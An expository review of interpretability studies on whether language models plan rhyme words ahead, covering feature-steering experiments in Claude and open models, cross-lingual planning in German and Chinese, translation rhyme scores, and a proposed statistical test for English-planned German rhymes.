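The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense in the second. A model can improvise, writing a sensible second line and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, but by then no word may fit. If the first line ends in *grab it* and the second begins "He put the carrot on the", nothing that makes sense is likely to rhyme. A model can instead plan, choosing a possible rhyme word early and writing the line to lead up to it.

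*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word, or some property of it, before reaching that word. In *backward planning*, it uses this representation to choose the words in between.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, the model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also affects the words that lead up to it. Being able to predict the later word from the model's vectors isn't enough. We could predict the later output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but counting in twos doesn't take a plan. A model can also plan forward without planning backward. After reading "The capital of Texas", it may already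 represent *Austin*, and this may be why it later writes *Austin*, but it would write *is* next whatever the capital was called.

### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of *small*, also gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet to complete, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

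When the researchers traced the causes of *rabbit* backwards, they found many of them at the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of *it* activated features for two candidate words, *rabbit* and *habit*, which then promoted *rabbit* at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the meaning at the end of the line to produce *rabbit*.

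The researchers tested this by changing the features in the original model. When they suppressed *rabbit* at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for *green* that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The *rabbit* features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce *like*. When the *rabbit* features were suppressed, the model replaced the comparison with a phrase that suited *habit*.

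In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting *rabbit* or *green* made the line end in that word 70% of the time. One poem opened with moonlight, and without injection Claude's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With *green* injected, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with *rabbit*, it described the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit. The injected plan overrode the rhyme with *light*, but the rest of each line still led sensibly to the new word.

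This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan in both directions, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder they used to extract features may have failed to capture them, or Claude may not have planned the word. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are private.

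### Last word or line break?

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between one and 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words in *-ight* and words in *-ing*, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. From 85 of these they computed a steering direction between two families, $A$ and $B$:

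$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar h_B - \bar h_A)$$

Here $\bar h_A$ is the average vector, at a given layer and position, for first lines that end in family $A$. The researchers added the direction at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The model then wrote 50 second lines for each of the 20 remaining first lines.

Steering at the last word worked in every model, and most then rhymed with the new family about as often as they normally rhymed with the right one. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

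The result for the last word is weak evidence of planning. A model that chooses a rhyme only when it is due must still use the end of the first line. If a researcher has made the vector for *brick* resemble the vector for *rain*, the rhyme will change even without planning. The newline is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme at that position must have come from earlier words.

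Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the rhyme word from a single vector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and the models under study completed the second lines. The researchers trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200.

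The rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, probes that predicted the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did far better. In the larger models, they predicted the rhyme more accurately from the newline than from the token after it. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

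To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as *fright* and *fear*. They copied vectors from the *fear* run into the *fright* run and checked which word the second line rhymed with. In one successful case, the line that began "and hoped that" continued with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme when they copied the vectors at every layer:

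| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could detect the rhyme from the internal state at the newline, but the models hardly used that information. Attention may copy information about the preceding word to the newline without any later layer using it. Like a probe, the logit lens can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

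In Gemma-3-27B, copying the last word's vector changes the rhyme until around layer 30 of 62, after which copying the newline's vector changes it instead. Five attention heads seem to carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Transferring only what these heads take from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for copying the whole newline vector at its best layer. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of first lines.

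The newline also had little influence in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word. The vector at the newline after the third line differed measurably between the two poems. When this vector was copied at every layer from the first poem into the second, 11 of 1,260 lines used the first poem's rhyme, compared with four without copying. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

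### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Backward planning should leave traces in the finished line. Maar and colleagues tested for them by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. The model then completed the remaining fragment, such as "And stood for years, enduring every", with no indication that it came from a poem. If the model had originally built the line to end in *trick*, it should still produce a word ending in *-ick* more often than chance.

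All 23 models did so. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. Lines that a model wrote under steering led back to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led back to their own.

Steering changed the rhyme family while the words of the first line stayed the same, so the topic of the lines is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Topic could explain a rhyme without steering, since a first line that ends in *night* may lead to a second line about stars, which a model could then complete with *light*. The test doesn't show how far ahead the models plan, because two or three well-chosen words before the rhyme might be enough to pass it.

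In Gemma-2-9B, the rhyme does seem to take effect mostly towards the end of the line. Maar and colleagues looked at points where steering sent the line in a new direction. They then removed the steering, but gave two attention heads the outputs they would have had with it. This restored most of the change in the model's preference between the two continuations:

| End of the first line | Continuation without steering | Continuation with steering | Change restored by two heads |
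|---|---|---|---|
| *reddish brick* | *every trick* | *sun and rain* | 89% |
| *striking pain* | *in vain* | *quite sick* | 59% |
| *bird's wing* | *where true joy will sing* | *bathed in golden light* | 93% |
| *majestic height* | *the day and the night* | *the ages they sing* | 66% |

Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline. But they make a large difference only at certain points, usually late in the line. In the first example, the two continuations are identical through "And stood for years, enduring".

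Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on 985 first lines covering 43 topics, and the largest model produced a full rhyme for about 60% of them, according to a pronouncing dictionary. Attribution graphs for this model showed little planning at the start of the second line. Partway through that line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the sound to be rhymed was then available in the second. Strengthening the features near the start of the second line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens early.

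To test for planning, the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the middle of the second line changed too. This alone does not show whether the middle changed in a way that prepared for the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it to the new rhyme. The model succeeded about equally often with both lines. They conclude that these models plan forward when writing couplets but show no strong backward planning.

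This result need not contradict that of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3, because the two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only the words of the unfinished line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, which could produce the new rhyme even if the earlier words in the line did not lead up to it. A modest amount of backward planning could therefore show up in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's.

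Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning a few words ahead. In some couplets, a feature for *night* was active before the model wrote *in the night*. When they used such features to steer the models in simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase containing the target word, such as *had a recurring dream*. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

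### A sound or a word?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented particular words at the line break, while the open models seem to represent mainly a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models to end a line in *light* rather than *night*, or the reverse. This changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may only develop in larger models.

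These models also have features that represent sounds. Gemma-2-9B has one that tends to respond to words rhyming with *night*. In Qwen3 models, when a line ends in *stayed*, separate features represent the vowel and the final *d*, and they respond to several spellings of the same sound. A model with only this information represents how the last word should sound, but it can leave the choice of word until the end of the line.

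Jacopin tried to make smaller models plan to end a line with a specific word. The models had to write the fourth line of a poem, and Jacopin injected a feature for a word such as *around* at the newline before that line. In one set of 720 lines by Gemma-2-2B, 703 began with *around*. A typical line, "Around the town, she went about", kept the poem's original rhyme. The feature made the model write the word immediately rather than at the end of the line.

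The intervention did not clearly increase rhyming with *around*. The number of lines ending in *around* or a word that rhymes with it rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines only repeated the injected word. Excluding lines in which *around* also appeared earlier, the number fell from 20 to 4. Three other combinations of model and transcoder showed no clear change in the rhyme either.

### Why the results differ

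| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the rhyme at the line break | Evidence of backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | features for single words | strong | yes |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | average difference between rhyme families | pronounced in two Gemma models | yes, in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6–14 billion | features for sounds | not separated from the last word | little |
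| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | whole vectors | only in Gemma-3-27B | not tested |
| Jacopin | four models, 0.6–2.6 billion | features for words, and whole vectors | none detected | none found |

Model size explains only part of the difference. The models Jacopin tested are far smaller than the others in which the line break mattered, and among the Gemma-3 models only the largest used the line break. But Llama-3.1-70B did not use it, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B did.

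The tokenizer might also matter. Gemma treats the comma and the newline at the end of a line as two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them into one. A separate newline token might be a convenient place to store the rhyme. But the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokenizer and don't use the newline, so having a separate token isn't sufficient either. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B.

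The way researchers find features matters too. Lindsey and colleagues started from a completed line and traced which features had contributed to its rhyme. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the available open transcoders and instead searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such features are likely to affect the next token, and the search can miss a plan that takes another form. Copying the whole newline vector avoids this problem, but Jacopin could do it only with Gemma-2-2B because Llama-3.2-1B rhymed too rarely on the poems the test required.

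Jacopin's experiments also show that the most effective place to intervene isn't necessarily where a plan is. In poems that stopped just before the rhyme word, injecting *around* at the last token raised that word's probability in Gemma-2-2B to 48%. Randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the last token, though a much weaker one. An intervention right before a word is due affects that word most directly, whether or not the model had planned it. This can't explain the result for Claude, where the effective position was several words before the rhyme.

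Jacopin suggests that the negative results may mean only models above a certain size plan, and does not treat them as a refutation of Lindsey and colleagues. The four studies of open models fit that view. They give good evidence that models use the last word of the first line to choose a rhyme, and some evidence that models prepare for the rhyme near the end of the second line. None of them found an open model that, like Claude, reliably represents specific rhyme words at the line break and builds the line around them.

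### Plans in other languages

These studies use only English couplets, so they don't show how a model plans rhymes in German. Anthropic presents the *rabbit* example alongside its finding that Claude shares features between languages. It takes that finding as evidence of an abstract space where thinking can happen "before being translated into specific languages", but the rhyme experiments did not test that idea.

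Where English could influence a rhyme depends on what the model plans. Suppose that the first line of a German couplet ends in *Nacht*. A model that looks back at this word for its sound will find *-acht*, which leads to *Macht* (power) or *Pracht* (splendour). To arrive at *Licht*, it would have to go from *Nacht* to the sound of *night*, then to *light*, and then back into German. A model that holds candidate words at the line break, as Claude did, could do this before starting the second line. Claude's *green* feature responded to that word in many contexts, even when it was misspelled, but this doesn't show whether it would also respond to *grün*.

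Hanna and Ameisen provide the only direct evidence about which language a model plans in, though their task did not involve rhyme. They gave Qwen3 models 411 Spanish descriptions, such as one of a sea animal with eight tentacles (*pulpo*, octopus). The models had to continue with the right article, *el* or *la*, which depends on the gender of the noun that follows. Some of the features that represented the planned noun responded to the English word for it, although English nouns have no grammatical gender.

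We would expect this if the model planned the Spanish noun in English, but the evidence is weak. The researchers found few such features, and changing them had little effect on the article. No model chose *la* in more than 60% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 may not be good enough at Spanish for this test. A feature for the concept of an octopus could also look English if most of the text used to label it was English.

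The models did better in Chinese, where a noun after a number needs a measure word that suits it, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". In one of the ten examples, someone hears singing from a cage and finds a bird inside. Features for *bird* were active before the model wrote the measure word. When the researchers replaced the features for a planned noun with those from another example, the largest model switched to that example's measure word in 52% of cases, compared with about 20% for the smallest.

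Qwen3 can therefore plan a noun in Chinese and choose an earlier word to suit it. But a measure word depends on which noun follows, not on how that noun sounds, so a model could choose the right measure word whether it had planned the Chinese word for "bird", the English word or only the concept.

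## Rhyme in German and other languages

Some generated German poems reportedly rhyme only when translated into English. Models often fail to rhyme in German, but nobody seems to have counted how many of the failed rhymes would work in English.

No known first report of the observation includes a date, a model and a poem, so it remains an anecdote. Similar reports from other languages are rare, and the closest ones don't support the idea that models plan rhymes in English. In *Ode to the Julia programming language by ChatGPT*, a thread on a programmers' forum, a user asked for a poem about Julia in Icelandic and got one with an English translation. The user guessed that ChatGPT had written the English first, because it was less bad, but also thought that the Icelandic might have come first, or that both were written together. Neither version rhymes. Earlier in the thread, ChatGPT had written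 a rhymed English ode to Julia, although the user hadn't asked for rhyme. If it had first drafted the Icelandic poem as rhymed English verse, the translation would probably have rhymed too.

Pinyin.info's *ChatGPT writes poetry in Pinyin, sort of* reproduces a sonnet that ChatGPT wrote in pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. The first two lines end in *mèngxiǎng* (dream) and *dìfāng* (place), and two later lines end in *shǒu* (hand) and *hòu* (after). Both pairs rhyme in Mandarin if one ignores the tones, and their English translations do not. But pinyin spells out the sounds, which probably makes rhyming easier than it is in Chinese characters.

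### From a failed rhyme to an English plan

A surplus of line endings that rhyme only in English would suggest that the model chose them by the sound of English words. The English nouns and verbs that Schut and colleagues decoded from the middle layers make such a plan conceivable, but don't show that a model uses their sound. Some pairs are also better evidence than others, as these constructed examples show:

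| German line endings | English equivalents | Rhyme in German | Rhyme in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Haus*, *Maus* | house, mouse | yes | yes |
| *Herz*, *Schmerz* | heart, pain | yes | no |
| *Licht*, *Nacht* | light, night | no | yes |
| *Liebe*, *Taube* | love, dove | no | yes |
| *Regen*, *Schmerz* | rain, pain | no | yes |

*Haus* and *Maus* can't show whether a model chooses rhymes by their German or English sound, because their translations, "house" and "mouse", also rhyme. *Herz* and *Schmerz* are a stock rhyme in German, but "heart" and "pain" don't rhyme, so a model that chose rhymes by their English sound would have no reason to pair them.

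*Licht* and *Nacht* are weaker evidence than they seem. Both end in *-cht*, so a model that judged German rhymes by the last few letters could pair them without any help from English. Because the two languages are related, German words in *-cht* often correspond to English words in *-ight*, as in *Recht* and *Macht* (*right* and *might*) or *Sicht* and *Nacht* (*sight* and *night*). Some of a model's German near-rhymes would therefore become full rhymes by accident when translated into English. Light and night are also obvious words for a poem about the evening. *Regen* and *Schmerz* (*rain* and *pain*) sound nothing alike in German, so a surplus of such pairs would be much harder to explain without English.

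Even these pairs will sometimes occur by chance. Suppose the English equivalents of two unrelated German words rhyme 1% of the time. Someone who reads 500 failed German rhymes will then find about five that work in English, and people remember and repeat those. Such pairs are evidence of an English plan only if they are more common than chance predicts, and checking that requires counting the other failures too.

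### Rhymes that the translator adds

A translator has some choice of words, which makes accidental rhymes more likely. *Taube* can mean either *dove* or *pigeon*, and a translator who has just written *love* may prefer *dove* because it rhymes. If two German words each have three acceptable translations, there are nine possible English pairs. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of rhyming, the chance that at least one rhymes is almost 9%. A translator can also rearrange a sentence so that a different word ends the line.

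Chat models sometimes add rhymes even when there is no meaning to translate. DonHopkins, a user of the forum Hacker News, asked GPT-4 for a poem in Simlish, the nonsense language of the *Sims* video games. The lines of the first stanza ended in *zib*, *drib*, *fraz* and *maz*. When DonHopkins asked for an English translation, GPT-4 wrote that Simlish has no real translation and produced a "creative interpretation" instead. The first four lines of the English version ended in *bright*, *flight*, *near* and *dear*, and its other two stanzas rhymed in the same way.

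GPT-4 must have added the rhymes while writing the English, because the Simlish words had no meanings from which it could have recovered an original English poem. However, the Simlish poem also rhymed, so GPT-4 may have copied its rhyme scheme. A German poem that fails to rhyme gives a weaker cue, but its short lines and regular stanzas could still prompt rhyme, and the conversation may include the user's request for a rhymed poem.

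Klumpp found that models often rhyme when translating poems, even when not asked to. Asked only for a German translation of Shakespeare's sonnets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced much of the rhyme scheme, and it reproduced just as much when asked to stay as close as possible to the meaning. Other models rhymed less. The sonnets also rhyme in the original, so this result doesn't show that a model would add rhyme to an unrhymed poem. Still, a chat model asked for a faithful translation may choose words because they rhyme, so a word-for-word gloss of the line endings would be better evidence than a finished English poem.

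### Why the German might fail to rhyme

If the translator can supply the English rhymes, only the lack of rhyme in the German still needs explaining. At least three explanations don't require the model to have planned in English.

The first is that tokens don't record how words sound. A tokenizer might keep *Nacht* whole and split *Pracht* (splendour) into *Pr* and *acht*. Nothing in these tokens shows that *Nacht* also contains *acht*, so the model has to learn from text that the two words rhyme. In the thread about Julia, one of ChatGPT's English poems paired *beloved* with *well-proved*, which end in the same letters but don't rhyme. The model could have learned such a pair from spelling or from older poems that use it.

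Splitting words into parts doesn't always make rhymes worse, though. In *Encoder-Decoder Framework for Interactive Free Verses with Generation with Controllable High-Quality Rhyming*, Pasini, López-Ávila and colleagues (2024) trained two English lyrics models from scratch, one with whole words as tokens and one with parts of words. The whole-word model rhymed worse, possibly because the other could use endings that several words shared. German spelling is also a more reliable guide to pronunciation than English spelling. Tokens can therefore explain why models make mistakes with rhyme, but they give no clear reason to expect more mistakes in German than in English.

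A model can also have information about how words sound and fail to use it. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested this in Chinese, where characters show much less about pronunciation than German spelling does. The models were generally better than people at giving the pinyin for single characters, but they had trouble recognising a well-known four-character idiom when the researchers replaced its characters with others that sound the same.

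The models did better when the researchers split this task into two steps, first writing the pinyin and then finding the idiom that it spells. For most models, the product of the two success rates was well above the rate for doing everything at once:

$$P(\text{pinyin} \mid \text{characters}) \times P(\text{idiom} \mid \text{pinyin}) > P(\text{idiom} \mid \text{characters})$$

For Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, the product was 0.956 × 0.826, or 79%, but the model found only 15% of the idioms directly. For GPT-4o, the figures were 94% and 62%. Yue and colleagues suggest that models connect words by sound mainly through a "sound layer", an intermediate representation of the pronunciation, rather than directly. They caution that this step may be unnecessary in languages with regular alphabetic spelling, such as Italian. If something similar happens in German, a model could give the correct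 pronunciation of *Licht* and *Nacht* when asked and still rhyme them in a poem.

The second explanation is a lack of rhymed German text in the training data. A model trained on fewer German poems has had fewer chances to learn which words rhyme and how to lead up to them, so it might choose a German line ending for its meaning and miss the rhyme. This also explains why the same model rhymes better in English.

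The third explanation concerns the later training that turns a language model into a chat model. Developers often have raters compare two answers and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. It's easy to see whether an English poem rhymes, and raters may prefer one that does. If most of the poems they compare are in English, the model will practice rhyming a lot in English and little in German. Early ChatGPT models often rhymed even when users asked them not to, which fits this explanation.

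Preference training could explain both parts of the anecdote. The model may fail to rhyme in German because it has had little practice, then rhyme the English translation because it habitually rhymes English verse. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model's German and English poems before and after preference training.

### Shakespeare in German

Klumpp's study of Shakespeare's sonnets gives the most detailed figures for German. It counts two lines as rhyming if they sound the same from the last stressed vowel onward and the consonants before that vowel differ. Following German convention, it ignores the difference between long and short vowels, and between vowels such as *ü* and *i*. The rhyme scheme of a typical sonnet requires seven pairs of lines to rhyme. If $p$ pairs rhyme in the translation and $c$ of them are among the $r$ pairs that the scheme requires, the score is

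$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{p + r}$$

A score of 1 means that exactly the right lines rhyme. In one of GPT-4o's versions of Sonnet 29, the first four lines end in *verbannt*, *Stand*, *gesandt* and *Hand*, and the next four in *Mann*, *dann*, *Plan* and *kann*. All four words in each group rhyme with each other, making six rhyming pairs per group and twelve in total. The rhyme scheme requires only four of these, and no other lines rhyme, so the score is 8/19, or 0.42. Rhymes in the wrong places lower the score, as do missing ones, so it isn't the share of rhymes that succeed.

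The average scores for the 154 sonnets were:

| Translator | Prompt asks only for a translation | Prompt asks for the same rhyme and metre | Prompt asks for the closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Five published human translations scored between 0.89 and 0.96. DeepL, a conventional translation program, scored 0.01.

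DeepL's result shows how translation from English can produce the pattern in the anecdote. Shakespeare's lines rhyme and DeepL's German lines almost never do, but a literal translation back into English would restore many of the rhymes. A model that drafted a rhymed English poem internally and translated it literally should also rhyme very rarely in German. When the prompt asked them to keep the original's form, all five models rhymed far more often than this. They must have used German sounds at some point, although they could have started with English words and replaced those that didn't rhyme in German.

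The failed rhymes are more informative than the scores. Klumpp prints three successive German versions of Sonnet 29 by GPT-4o, in which nine of the 21 required pairs don't rhyme. The English equivalents of these nine pairs wouldn't rhyme either. In five of the pairs, the stressed vowels match but the sounds after them differ, as in *dich* (you) and *bricht* (breaks), or *hochverehrt* (highly revered) and *leer* (empty). The failures seem to be narrowly missed German rhymes.

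This evidence comes from one model translating one sonnet, not writing a new poem. But the prompt contained Shakespeare's English rhymes, which should have made English-only pairs more likely, and there were none. Klumpp does find signs of English in the grammar, such as the incorrect genitive *Menschens* in one version, which follows the English pattern of adding an *s*. The more closely the translations followed the sonnet form, the more often they contained grammatical errors or lines that made no sense.

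GPT-5 and o4-mini made a different mistake. When the prompt asked for the original form, they produced many identical rhymes, in which the consonants before the stressed vowel also match, as in *Stand* and *Verstand* (mind). German poets usually avoid these. About two thirds of GPT-5's translations and almost half of o4-mini's contained at least two such pairs. Klumpp's score doesn't count them as rhymes, so it underestimates how often GPT-5's line endings sounded alike. An English rhyme plan wouldn't explain these pairs, because the problem is that they sound too similar in German.

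GPT-4o's score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 when it was asked to improve the form of its own translation, and to 0.79 after a second revision. Having it identify the rhyme scheme and metre first made little difference, which suggests that it already recognised a sonnet and that the difficulty was in finding German words that fit.

Translating a sonnet is harder than writing one, because a translator can't freely change the meaning to get a rhyme. These scores may therefore underestimate how well the models rhyme in their own German poems. But the sonnets and their German translations were probably in the training data, which may have made this test easier.

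### Rhyme in Chinese and in song lyrics

Yue and colleagues also tested rhyme in Chinese. They gave models a line from a song and asked for a sentence that rhymed with it. In the easier version only the last syllable had to rhyme, and in the harder one the last two. The researchers divided Chinese syllables into 18 rhyme groups and rejected answers that copied the ending of the original line. The table shows how often the models succeeded:

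| Model | Last syllable | Last two syllables |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 83.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 97.0% | 84.8% |

If a model ignored Chinese sounds and all the groups were equally common, it would get the last syllable right about one time in 18, or 6%. GPT-4o succeeded 83% of the time, so it can't have been choosing most of its endings by the sound of their English equivalents. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, had almost the same result. The weakest model in the table, GLM4-9B, is Chinese too, which suggests that a model can rhyme poorly in Chinese without being centred on English.

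Written reasoning made the biggest difference in the harder task. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about ten times as often as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. DeepSeek-R1 can write down the pronunciation, try several endings and reject those that don't fit. But Qwen3-8B did worse with reasoning because it often repeated the same sentences or characters.

The reasoning also shows how some rhymes fail. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes treated *qù* and *gǔ* as rhymes because both end in *u* in pinyin, although the letter stands for a different vowel in each. Other errors came from misidentifying the last or second-last character in a line. Neither kind of error involves English. But Yue and colleagues didn't record whether the failed pairs would rhyme in English translation, so their results can't rule out a small surplus of pairs that would.

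The lyrics models that Pasini and colleagues trained are several years behind current chat models, but they allow a comparison across 13 languages. The researchers had them write the last word of each line before the whole line. In English, this raised the share of intended rhymes that succeeded from 35% to 90% when the program generated 20 versions and kept the one that best fitted the rhyme scheme.

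A single model trained on all 13 languages did much worse. Its success rate was 55% in English, 52% in French, 47% in Dutch, 42% in German, 33% in Spanish and 24% in Finnish. Pasini and colleagues conclude that learning to rhyme in many languages at once is difficult, and note that the average is more than 40 points below the English-only model's. But part of this gap probably comes from the step that selects the output. The English-only model reached 90% with this step and 56% without it, and the multilingual model seems not to have used it.

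The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how much text in each language the underlying model had learned from, most of which was English. This would explain why English came first, but not the whole order. Spanish did worse than German despite having the most lyrics in the training set. The rhyme checker may also have contributed to the differences, since the researchers adapted it from one for English and acknowledge that it may miss exceptions in other languages.

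They also trained an English model on pronunciations alongside lyrics, to teach it about sound directly. It rhymed worse than the model trained only on lyrics. Like the Chinese results, this suggests that a model doesn't automatically use its knowledge of pronunciation when it writes a rhyme.

### Whether current models still fail

GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in Klumpp's test. There seems to be no comparable German test of models released in 2026, so it's unclear how often current models fail. The Chinese results suggest that models that write out their reasoning should rhyme more reliably, and Klumpp's results suggest that revision helps in German. But GPT-5 already used reasoning for some prompts and still scored well below the human translators, partly because of its identical rhymes.

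Perfect German rhymes from a current model would count against the simplest form of English planning, in which the model chooses *light* and *night* and then translates them, but they wouldn't rule out English at an earlier stage. A model could start with *light* as a rhyme for *night*, then replace *Licht* with *Macht* because *Licht* doesn't rhyme with *Nacht*. The finished poem would be the same if the model had chosen its rhymes by their German sound from the beginning. We would also expect perfect rhymes from a model that plans in concepts and then finds German words for them, whether or not those concepts are closer to English.

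We need to look at which words a model pairs when its rhymes fail, because a high failure rate alone wouldn't settle whether it plans them in English. Suppose two models each miss 20 rhymes out of 100. If eight of the first model's failed pairs rhyme when translated into English and none of the second's do, only the first gives any reason to suspect an English plan. Such evidence is harder to collect from better models. A model that misses only two rhymes in 100 would have to write 1,000 rhymed pairs to produce 20 failures.

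## Testing whether a German rhyme is planned in English

Nobody seems to have published a test of how a model plans rhymes in a language other than English. In the closest experiment, Hanna and Ameisen changed a model's choice of Chinese measure word by replacing its features for the noun that follows. They also ran a stricter version in which they held the model's other features fixed, so that the replaced features could affect the next word only directly. This roughly halved the effect, which suggests that the planned noun acts partly through intermediate steps. But the experiment involved no rhyme and couldn't show whether the plan was in Chinese or English.

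Researchers could combine the existing methods into a three-step test for German. The counts and percentages in this proposal are invented unless they come from a named study. The test starts with finished poems, which anyone can collect from a chat model, and then examines internal states, which requires an open model.

### Counting line endings

Researchers would ask a model in German for rhymed poems on everyday topics, with written reasoning switched off so that the model can't draft an English version first. If each poem is a quatrain rhyming *abab*, it has two pairs of lines that should rhyme, so a model that misses one rhyme in five would have to write 250 quatrains to produce 100 failed pairs.

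Next, a translator who can't see the rest of the poem looks up each end word in a German–English dictionary and takes the first translation listed. This keeps the translator from choosing words because they rhyme. The translation should keep the word's grammatical form, so *ging* becomes *went*, not *go*. A pair counts as a hit if the English words rhyme and the German ones don't.

Some hits will occur by chance, so the researchers need to run the same test on German verse by human poets. Human poets rarely miss a rhyme, but their poems contain many pairs of lines that don't have to rhyme, such as the first two lines of an *abab* quatrain. These pairs give a baseline, provided the poems were originally written in German and cover similar topics. The same kind of pairs in the model's own poems give a second baseline, which reflects the model's vocabulary. If the model plans rhymes in English,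 hits should be more common where lines are supposed to rhyme than where they aren't.

Suppose that 2% of the human pairs are hits and that the model has nine hits among 100 failed pairs. If the model's true rate were also 2%, the probability of at least nine hits would be

$$P(X \ge 9) = \sum_{k=9}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{100-k} \approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 5,300. This treats the 2% as exact, but in practice it's an estimate from a limited number of human pairs:

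| Human pairs | Hits among them | Probability of so large a surplus if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (rate known exactly) | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 2 | 3% |

Collecting more human verse is easy and makes the result much clearer. Collecting more failed pairs from the model also helps. With 100 pairs and a known baseline of 2%, the test needs six hits to reach the usual 5% significance level. A model with a true rate of 5% would produce six or more only 38% of the time. With 400 pairs, the test would detect such a model more than 90% of the time.

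These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from poems on similar topics won't be. Suppose six of the nine hits are *Licht* and *Nacht* (light and night), and removing all repeated pairs leaves four hits among 80. The probability of getting at least four hits by chance is then about 8%, so the surplus is no longer convincing. Poems from the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, so researchers could calculate margins of error by resampling whole prompts. Ma and Rui, who had repeated completions of the same first lines, similarly resampled whole pairs of first lines instead of single completions.

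Cognates, related words such as *Licht* and *light*, are a more serious problem because they can turn German near-rhymes into full English rhymes. For example, *Licht*, *Nacht*, *Recht*, *Sicht* and *Frucht* (light, night, right, sight and fruit) form ten pairs. Nine don't rhyme in German, but five of those nine rhyme in English. Near-rhymes may well be common, since about a fifth of the English couplets by the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen steered matched only in the vowel. A baseline from unrelated line endings would greatly underestimate how many English rhymes cognates produce. The researchers should therefore count German pairs with the same final consonants separately and rely mainly on pairs with different ones, like *Regen* and *Schmerz* (rain and pain).

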